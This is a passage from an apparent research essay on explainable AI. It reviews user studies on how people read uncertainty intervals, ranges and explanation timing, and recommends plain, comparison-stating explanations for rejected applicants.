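A more recent study gives the objection more support. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed forecasts of staffing needs to 16 hospital staff, with and without 95% intervals. Participants identified the days that required action almost perfectly, but often failed to identify the days with the most or least uncertain forecasts, even though the screen included a note on how to read the intervals. The intervals mainly lowered participants' average confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale, while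 their answers to the other questions did not get significantly worse. The study was small and concerned forecasts, not attributions.

Readers can sometimes use ranges well. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from a model. People who saw ranges of feature values that would change the model's prediction estimated prices better than people who saw no explanation, while people who saw feature importance scores did not do significantly better. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, although the paper calls the ranges superior. These ranges also described possible changes to a house, not uncertainty about an attribution.

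Even experts can misread the labels on a plot. In a user study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for plotting how features interact, all the participants had extensive experience with machine learning. Some were still unsure at first what "uncertainty" in the plots meant, and one thought it meant the uncertainty of the model's prediction. The label in a report should therefore be "range over five draws of applicants" instead of "uncertainty".

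The timing of an explanation may matter too. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), explanations of why an AI's answer might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when people saw them only at moments of high trust. They helped less when people always saw them, and in one setting they did harm. This indirectly supports showing a second comparison only when it changes a conclusion.

None of these studies settles the objection, because none varied the background rows or the reference population. In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 papers and concluded that explanations which account for uncertainty "remain in their infancy". A direct test would give rejected applicants a plain headline, a headline that names its comparison, or the full tables, and measure what they believe about the decision and what they would change. Without such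 evidence, it seems best to give applicants only the sentences that passed the checks, with any necessary comparison stated, and to keep the full report for reviewers and anyone who asks.
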